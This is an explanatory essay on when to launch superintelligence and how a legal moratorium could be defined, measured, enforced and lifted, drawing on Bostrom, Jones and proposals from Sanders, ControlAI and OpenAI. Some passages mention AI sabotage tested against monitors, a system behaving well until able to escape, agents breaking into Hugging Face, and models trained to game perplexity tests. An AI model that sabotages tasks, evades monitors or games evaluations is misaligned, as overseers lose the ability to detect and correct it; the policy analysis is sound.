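In his simplest model, people choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. They have 40 more years on average without it, but if they launch it and survive, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, and live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit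 would be 33 per cent.

People can also wait while the technology becomes safer. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, and calculates the delay that gives people the longest expected lives:

| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
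| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when the risk is high and progress is moderate. If progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes small, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little.

Impatience makes people more cautious in this model, because most of the years they might gain are far in the future. If each year counts for 3 per cent less than the year before, the 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of about 33 and the 40 years to about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never then falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. If life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life today, the limit rises to 72 per cent.

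Bostrom also allows for people who value extra years less when they already have many. Few people, for example, would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left. When his model includes this caution, impatience and a doubled quality of life, launching at a high risk can still be best. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is after about eight years, when the risk is still 21 per cent.

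The short waits depend heavily on one simplification. To match an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom's model has 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but the actual figure is about 0.75 per cent. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, so a short delay costs fewer lives than he assumes. His formula for the best wait is

*t* = ln[*p*(*d* + *r*) ÷ (*d* − *m*)] ÷ *r*

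where *p* is the initial risk, *r* is the rate at which it shrinks, and *d* and *m* are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. With a 20 per cent risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105. A death rate of 2.5 per cent gives a wait of 8 months, and 0.75 per cent gives about 11 years. The true answer is a little below 11, because today's population would die faster as it aged, but it is still a matter of years.

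### When to pause

Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the time before anyone has AGI from a pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI is built, since researchers can then test the system directly and use it to help them. In his examples, the risk falls by 70 per cent a year for the first few months, then 25 per cent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. If AGI is five years away and would carry a 20 per cent risk today, the best pause once it arrives is about nine months. If the risk today would be 50 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years.

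Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If people could also choose how fast to reach AGI, hurrying would often be best in his model. In one case where AGI would normally take ten years, the best plan is to get it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it.

This assumes that people can study a nearly superintelligent system without losing control of it, and that they will stop once they have it. Racing would make stopping harder. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to work on safety, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that current leads last only a few months, too short for many of the pauses his model recommends.

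Progress against ageing could make waiting for AGI much less deadly. Suppose people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, without AGI. Bostrom calculates that waiting 50 years would then expose them to no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. Anyone who wants a long moratorium therefore has a good reason to fund research on ageing. Bostrom tests how such a breakthrough would change the best launch date but doesn't estimate how likely one is.

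Critics mostly attack the premise that only existing people count. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the comments on the paper, one critic complained that the premise determines the answer before the modelling starts. He asked readers to imagine that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out a happy life. He thought nearly any politician would call that a catastrophe, although no existing person would die sooner.

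Bostrom replied that voters and governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. His earlier work had explored the other extreme, and he thought it was useful to work out what each view implies. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when the question was worded most plainly.

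The critic is right that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about them at all. Someone who thinks losing the future would be as bad as the death of everyone alive should require only half as much added safety from each year of delay as someone who gives future people no weight. Bostrom says his paper leaves out considerations that a policy would need, but readers can easily forget this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, introduced the paper in his newsletter under a heading in which he wrote that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it", though he then describes the risk (Clark (2026), *Import AI 445*).

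### Riches against survival

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones examines how much danger people should accept to become richer. In his model, AI makes incomes grow quickly but carries the same risk each year of ending the world. People can run the AI for as long as they like and then stop for good.

Suppose AI raises incomes by 10 per cent a year with a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. Another year of AI gives people a 10 per cent raise and a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. As they get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another raise, so at some point they should stop. That point comes when a year of life is worth ten times what people consume in a year. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today, the results are:

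| Value of doubling income again | Best time to stop | Income by then | Chance of extinction by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last doubling | After 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half the last doubling | After 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| A quarter of the last doubling | After 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

The first row uses what economists call log utility. Jones describes models that use it as "remarkably unconcerned with existential risk". In the other rows, there is a limit to how much good money can do, so even unlimited wealth is worth only a limited risk. With the numbers in the second row, infinite wealth would be worth a one-time extinction risk of at most 14 per cent.

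Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI also makes them live longer. Extra wealth does little for someone who is already rich, but an extra healthy year may be worth nearly as much to them as the last one. So the case for a large gamble depends much more on whether superintelligence would cure ageing than on whether it would make people rich. Someone who expects wealth but no great medical progress should accept only a small risk, unless they think every doubling of income is worth as much as the last.

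In the basic model, stopping doesn't make AI any safer. Houlden (2024), in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, explored versions in which safety improves during a pause and the economy can grow without AI. Both changes make a pause more attractive.

### Learning by doing and by waiting

All these calculations assume the odds are known. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, instead assume that nobody knows at first whether a technology is good or bad, and that people find out in two ways. They learn by doing, when they scale the technology up and see what happens, which is risky because they can't reverse the scaling. They also learn by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear whatever the scale, but waiting postpones any benefits.

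Suppose a technology has a 70 per cent chance of being good. If it is good, scaling it up is worth 100 now or 90 in a year. If it is bad, scaling it up does 150 of harm that nobody can undo. A year's wait would reveal which it is:

1. Scaling up now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150, or 25 on average.
2. Waiting, and then scaling up only if the technology is good, is worth 0.7 × 90, or 63.

So waiting is better even though going ahead looks worthwhile. Economists call the extra 38 an option value, since it comes from keeping the option to stop. But a company that would suffer only a tenth of the harm gets 65.5 on average by scaling up now and 63 by waiting, so it will go ahead even though society would do better if it waited.

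Koh and Sanguanmoo's remedy is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator raises or leaves in place as evidence comes in. They prove that when the regulator doesn't know everything the company has learned or exactly what it wants, no other policy does better in the worst case. In their model, the company is more willing to gamble than society is, so if it chooses to go slower than the limit, it probably has a good reason, and society benefits too. They also prove that, among the policies that do equally well in the worst case, the speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

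This is a better guide than a launch date fixed in advance, because the right speed depends on what people discover. Bostrom's model with safety tests leads to a similar conclusion, that launches should come sooner when tests go well and later when they don't. But Koh and Sanguanmoo model only one company, so no rival can overtake it while it waits. Scaling up in small steps is also safe only if the early steps give warning, which they wouldn't if a system behaved well until it was powerful enough to escape.

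Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that the 2023 open letter asking for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. They published this version of their paper in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In their model, the break-in would count as new evidence and might be a reason to hold the cap where it is.

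### What the sums leave out

Bostrom's comparison treats eight billion people as a single surgical patient. A surgeon needs the patient's consent no matter how good the odds are, and most of those people have never given it.

Average life expectancy also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could equally be the expected share of the population that dies. Under his simplest model, it would then be justified to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, since 3 per cent of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. A gamble in which everybody faces the same odds is fairer, because nobody lives for centuries at the expense of people who died, but average life expectancy can be the same in both cases.

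People's stakes in the timing also vary greatly with age. In a rich country, a 90-year-old has roughly a 15 per cent chance of dying within a year, and a ten-year-old about 0.01 per cent. If each thought only of their own survival, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by 15 percentage points to satisfy the 90-year-old, but by only 0.01 points to satisfy the child. But many old people would accept a longer wait for their grandchildren's sake, and some young people would want a shorter one for their grandparents' sake.

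Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. He rejects the view that someone who reaches about 70 has already had a full life. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

Bostrom's argument is convincing for a dying patient who would certainly get the cure, but less so for the poor, because a superintelligence's owners might not share its benefits with them. He does not address that possibility in his paper. If the poor bear the same risk as the owners but get much less of the gain, giving them priority is a reason to settle how the benefits will be shared before anyone launches a superintelligence.

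A delay could also become permanent without anyone choosing that. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. This could happen even without indecision. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, each generation of leaders may postpone the launch and leave the decision to the next. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but a single world authority would have no competitors.

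The possibility that a moratorium becomes permanent matters most to people who care about the distant future. They would lose almost nothing from a century's delay, but never building superintelligence might waste most of what humanity could achieve. Suppose a moratorium would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points but had a 15 per cent chance of becoming permanent. If permanent relinquishment were as bad as extinction, the moratorium would do more harm than good. If it destroyed only a quarter of the future's value, the expected loss would be equivalent to a 3.75 per cent risk of extinction, and the moratorium would be well worth having. The lower figure is more plausible, because people without superintelligence would still be alive and could change their minds.

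## What an enforceable limit on superintelligence would need

How lawmakers write a moratorium on superintelligence, and who enforces it, largely determine whether it ends too late, ends too early or never takes hold. A working limit has to define what it forbids and give inspectors something to measure before anyone has built it. It also needs a way to catch violators, penalties that deter them, some leverage over other countries and a rule for lifting the limit. No proposal made by December 2026 has all of these.

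### The proposals

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published in October 2025. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. American lawmakers who wanted to halt construction of new data centres quoted the letter in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026).

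In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause advanced AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

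The House and Senate versions of the bill went to committees, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both will expire when this Congress ends in early January, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the legislation in the next one, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. His Democratic allies won both chambers in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. But President Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

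Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants every country to ban superintelligence, with international agreements to back up the bans. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. ControlAI drafted the bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Britain on 8 September (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

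OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 would let developers keep making AI more capable, but only in stages. Before passing each threshold, they would have to show that their safeguards were good enough. NDTV Profit reported that Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | When the restriction would end | Status in December 2026 |
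|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | An open letter with no legal force |
| American bill, the ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | If Congress repealed it | In committee, and due to lapse in January |
| American bill, the pause | Training or changing systems above 10^25 operations | Once a new department had staff and rules | The same |
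| British bill | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence | If Parliament repealed it | No government support, so unlikely to pass |
| Miotti's plan | Superintelligence in every country | Open-ended | Draft bills in Britain and the United States, but no law |
| OpenAI's limits | Passing a capability threshold without adequate safeguards | Separately for each threshold, once developers showed the safeguards | A proposal without agreed thresholds |

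### Defining what is forbidden

Sanders and Casar have already had to change their definition of superintelligence. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that ordinary chatbots already fit that description, since they pass exams in law, medicine and programming. The bill they introduced three weeks later required a system to exceed people across most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

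That is better, but there is no agreed list of domains. If a regulator tested 200 kinds of work, a company could stop at 99, or argue for years about which tests should count. The regulator would also have to decide whether to compare the system with an average worker or the best one.

A worse problem is that these tests can only be run on a system that already exists, and if that system fits the definition, the ban has already failed. Sanders and Casar deal with this by also restricting what they call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. Inspectors can test existing models for all of these. But almost any chatbot can deceive people if a user asks it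 to write a convincing lie, so the department would have to decide how much deception to allow.

The British bill defines a superintelligence without comparing machines with people, as a system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. This definition focuses on the harm that worries most supporters of a ban, but it might also cover a program good only at breaking into government computers, which few people would call superintelligent.

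Both bills ban systems based on their capabilities, so a developer couldn't avoid the ban by proving that its superintelligence was benevolent. OpenAI's limits would also cover aligned systems. This is a considerable change from the company's position in November 2025, which was only that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to align and control it, according to *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025). A limit on aligned systems also partly answers the objection that people should govern themselves even if a kind machine would do it better. The American ban answers it more fully, because the department could not raise the limit later.

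### A trigger that inspectors can measure

The number of operations used in training is popular with lawmakers because it is easy to calculate in advance, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and how long they will run. A regulator can therefore stop a run before it starts. The European Union already uses 10^25 operations to decide which general-purpose models need extra safety checks. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about twice that many. So the American pause would cover systems far less capable than a superintelligence, which would give a wide margin of safety but also stop much harmless work.

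The number of operations used to train a model is an imperfect guide to its capability. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, and the small model will pick up many of the large one's abilities with a fraction of the computation. Models also do better when they spend longer reasoning about each question, and that computation happens after training. A company that stayed just under the threshold could still improve its products a good deal in these ways.

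OpenAI would rather measure what a model has learned. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. Suppose a model reads a four-word sentence and, just before each word, had given that word a probability of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4:

1. Multiplying the probabilities gives 1/64.
2. The fourth root, because there are four words, is about 0.35.
3. One divided by 0.35 is about 2.8, which is the model's perplexity.

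The model had a perplexity of about 2.8, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.8 equally likely words each time. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Developers can predict it fairly accurately from smaller training runs, so a regulator could use the prediction before the full run began.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that they miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has published its own models' progress, but it calculated the figures on internal code, so outsiders can't check them. An independent body could solve part of these problems by testing every model on the same secret texts. Cheating would be harder to prevent, since a company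 could train a model to predict those texts badly while leaving its other abilities intact. Nobody knows what perplexity a superintelligence would have.

These are reasons to use perplexity along with other tests, as OpenAI suggests. For the first threshold, the company mainly wants developers to show that they can monitor their models, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. The idea builds on an essay Pachocki published on 22 November, described in News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Examiners could test monitoring by, for example, training a model to sabotage some of its tasks and counting how often the developer's monitors notice. If the monitors caught 95 per cent of attempts, a model that made 100 attempts would still succeed about five times. So examiners would need to base the pass mark on how much damage a single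 success could do.

### Catching cheats

Large AI models are much harder to hide than dangerous microbes, which multiply by themselves and can be grown with a vaccine maker's equipment in a building that looks like any other laboratory. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on ASML's machines to print them. Three companies make nearly all the fast memory the chips need. Governments could require these firms to record every chip they sell, then check that the chips are where their owners claim.

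Large training runs need a lot of hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A single chip would need almost 800 years to do 10^25 operations, so finishing in three months would take about 3,200 chips. They would cost about $100 million and use as much electricity as a few thousand homes. A run 100 times as large, which is probably closer to what the leading developers now do, would need about 320,000 chips and a power supply that would be very hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies.

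Finding the chips doesn't reveal what they are being used for, since the same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposes a way to check. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were working on. The developer would have to tell inspectors how it trained the model, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see whether it could have produced the saved records. They could do this without learning much else about the model, which might make rival companies and countries more willing to allow inspections.

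Smuggling would weaken any such system. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Even 10,000 chips is three times as many as a training run of 10^25 operations needs. China also makes some advanced chips, so no register could be complete without its help.

Better algorithms are a more lasting problem, because they let a developer get the same capability from fewer chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, which means that it falls to roughly a third each year. Suppose that continues, that there are a million registered chips, and that inspectors check 1,000 of them at random, always discovering what each one is doing:

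| Years from now | Operations needed to match today's 10^25 run | Chips needed for three months | Chance that inspectors find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 3,200 | 96% |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 66% |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 120 | 11% |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 13 | 1% |

A threshold fixed at 10^25 would be of little use by then, since a developer could stay well below it and still have a model that is 243 times as efficient. The American bill would let the head of the new department change the number every year. To keep forbidding the same capability, that official would have to lower the threshold by two-thirds every year, and after five years the rule would apply to equipment that a university department might own.

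The table may be too pessimistic. Some new algorithms help only with very large models, and researchers would discover fewer of them if they couldn't run large experiments. Superintelligence might also need far more than 10^25 operations, so it could take longer before the limit had to cover small groups of chips. But nobody knows how many operations it would need, so a government can't tell in advance how many years a limit on hardware will last.

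### Penalties

Under the American bill, people who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders compares to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". The department could also order a dangerous system off the internet or have it disabled, and the government could seize assets connected with a violation, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide.

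These penalties should deter an ordinary company. They would do less to deter someone who expected superintelligence to make him more powerful than the courts, and they would be useless once an uncontrolled system had escaped. The law therefore has to punish early steps, while the government is still much stronger than the offender. The bill does this by requiring companies to submit plans before they begin development, so an executive who skipped that step would be breaking the law while her model was still harmless.

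A numerical trigger also helps prosecutors. To prove recklessness, they normally have to show that the defendant knew about a serious risk and ignored it. An engineer who honestly believed that her model was far from superintelligence might be acquitted, but she would find it harder to explain ignoring a limit on the number of operations.

Prison sentences for individuals also give employees a reason to refuse illegal work or report it. If 100 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one will is about 87 per cent. If AI did most of the research and only ten people knew, the chance would fall to 18 per cent. Governments can therefore rely less on whistleblowers as AI developers automate more of their own work.

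### Other countries

Trump told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and many opponents of a ban agree that a country that stopped alone would hand the lead to its rivals. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address the concern that China would take the lead if the United States paused alone.

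The objection is much stronger against the pause than against the ban. The pause would immediately stop American companies from training any leading model, including models for medical research. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a recent American regulator, took a year to open after Congress created it in 2010. If the Department of Artificial Intelligence took as long, America's lead over China, which is rarely more than a year, could be gone before officials had written any rules.

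A country that banned only superintelligence would give up very little until its companies were close to building one. Miotti adds that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, including the one that built it. If he is right, a lead in building one isn't worth having. But rival governments would have to believe this too, because one that thought it could control a superintelligence would see an American ban as an opportunity.

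Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a British peer, thinks rivals might be persuaded to stop. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he argues that military powers share an interest in a halt because a race could make them lose control of their own armed forces, in which AI is increasingly embedded. He also points out that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. Anyone whose support depends on others joining needs reliable evidence about what the others are doing, so chip inspections matter even between countries that would both prefer to stop.

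The American and British bills and Miotti's plan therefore all include diplomacy. The American bill would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban and to use policies such as export controls to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence abroad. Miotti would begin with agreements between pairs of countries. This is more practical than waiting for everyone, because only a handful of countries have enough chips or make the machinery to produce them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows the danger of requiring too many ratifications. It has never come into force because several of the 44 named countries that must ratify it have not done so.

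A country could also pass a ban that took effect only when inspectors confirmed that its main rivals had stopped, so that it would keep its lead if they refused. But each country might wait for another to pass such a law first, although two governments could agree to bring their laws into force on the same day.

### Lifting the limit

The Statement on Superintelligence has the clearest conditions for ending a prohibition, but it doesn't name anyone to judge whether they have been met. If four-fifths of AI researchers thought superintelligence was safe and Geoffrey Hinton didn't, people would disagree about whether that was broad consensus. The researchers counted would also include some who hoped to build it. A law would need to name the judges, exclude people with a financial stake, and state how much agreement is enough.

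The American pause has a different fault, which is that it would end once a department had staff and rules, even if nobody had made AI safer. A president who wanted the pause to continue could leave posts empty, and one who opposed it could fill them quickly and approve weak rules. The pause might also obstruct the safety research that would justify ending it. The Standard reports that nobody could modify or fine-tune the systems under the pause, and researchers often have to do both to study a model's faults or correct them. Lawmakers could fix this by exempting supervised safety research.

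The permanent ban has no condition for lifting it. Some of its supporters inside AI companies don't seem to want it to last forever. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future", according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Congress could repeal the ban, but it would have no agreed standard for what evidence would justify repeal, and it might never act.

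OpenAI's limits have the opposite problem, because the company would raise them as safeguards improved and as "human capabilities grow". If a person working with an AI assistant counts as more capable than the same person alone, every new model could justify a higher limit for the next one. OpenAI also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. If developers enforced their own limits, they would be judging whether they could release a more profitable product.

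A limit should be easier to tighten than to loosen, because people can lift an unnecessary halt but might not regain control of a superintelligence. The law could let a regulator impose a halt immediately on evidence of danger, but require independent examiners and the legislature to approve lifting it. It could also require the legislature to vote every two years on whether to lift the halt, so that a halt does not continue merely because nobody acted.

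### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A limit that works might require governments to have powers that are dangerous in themselves. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (a mix of good and harm). Nobody has drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thought this was mostly luck. Physicists might have discovered, for example, that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

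Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will eventually invent a "black ball", a technology that will very probably devastate civilisation unless the world changes in at least one important way. At present, governments can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, countries can't reliably enforce rules on one another, and some of the world's billions of people would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom thought nobody had good grounds to be confident that the hypothesis was false, though he did not claim to have proved it.

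If it is true, preventing a disaster could require extraordinarily good policing, a strong global authority, or both. To illustrate such policing, Bostrom imagined a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone would have to wear a device with cameras and microphones, computers would analyze the recordings, and officers would step in when someone seemed to be making a forbidden weapon.

Bostrom recognised that a government with these powers could become a tyranny that opponents might never be able to remove. By his own definition, that could be an existential catastrophe. Suppose enforcement cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If a permanent tyranny would be as bad as the disaster, enforcement would be worth having only if its yearly chance of producing one were below 0.9 per cent. Nobody can measure how much enforcement would reduce the risk of disaster or how likely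 it would be to produce a tyranny, and the people asking for the powers are likely to underestimate the risk of tyranny.

OpenAI's leaders made a similar argument in 2023, warning that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime. But they also proposed an international authority that would inspect AI systems and test whether developers met safety standards, as Tiền Phong's *OpenAI kêu gọi kìm hãm trí tuệ nhân tạo* reported. They admitted that they didn't yet know how people around the world could decide on limits together.

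The best reply is that Bostrom's panopticon is a response to weapons anyone can make at home, and superintelligence can't currently be made that way. Inspectors would need to watch chip factories and large data centres rather than homes, and most people would never meet one. Countries could share the job so that no single government controlled it. Inspectors would still have access to valuable secrets, but this would threaten freedom far less than making everyone wear a camera around their neck.

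That reply gets weaker as algorithms improve. If 13 chips could eventually do what 3,200 do now, inspectors would have to watch small companies and universities, and later perhaps private homes. Governments could postpone this by limiting the production of advanced chips, though scientists and hospitals use those chips too. Vitalik Buterin, who wants defences that don't concentrate power, would prefer to avoid such surveillance by making society harder to attack. This could work against stolen passwords and engineered viruses, but nobody has a defence against a superintelligence that has escaped human control.

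Governments could also restrict research on better algorithms, which would mean controlling knowledge, as Joy proposed in 2000. American law already treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979, officials used this law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. They gave up after six months, when a newspaper published much of the same information.
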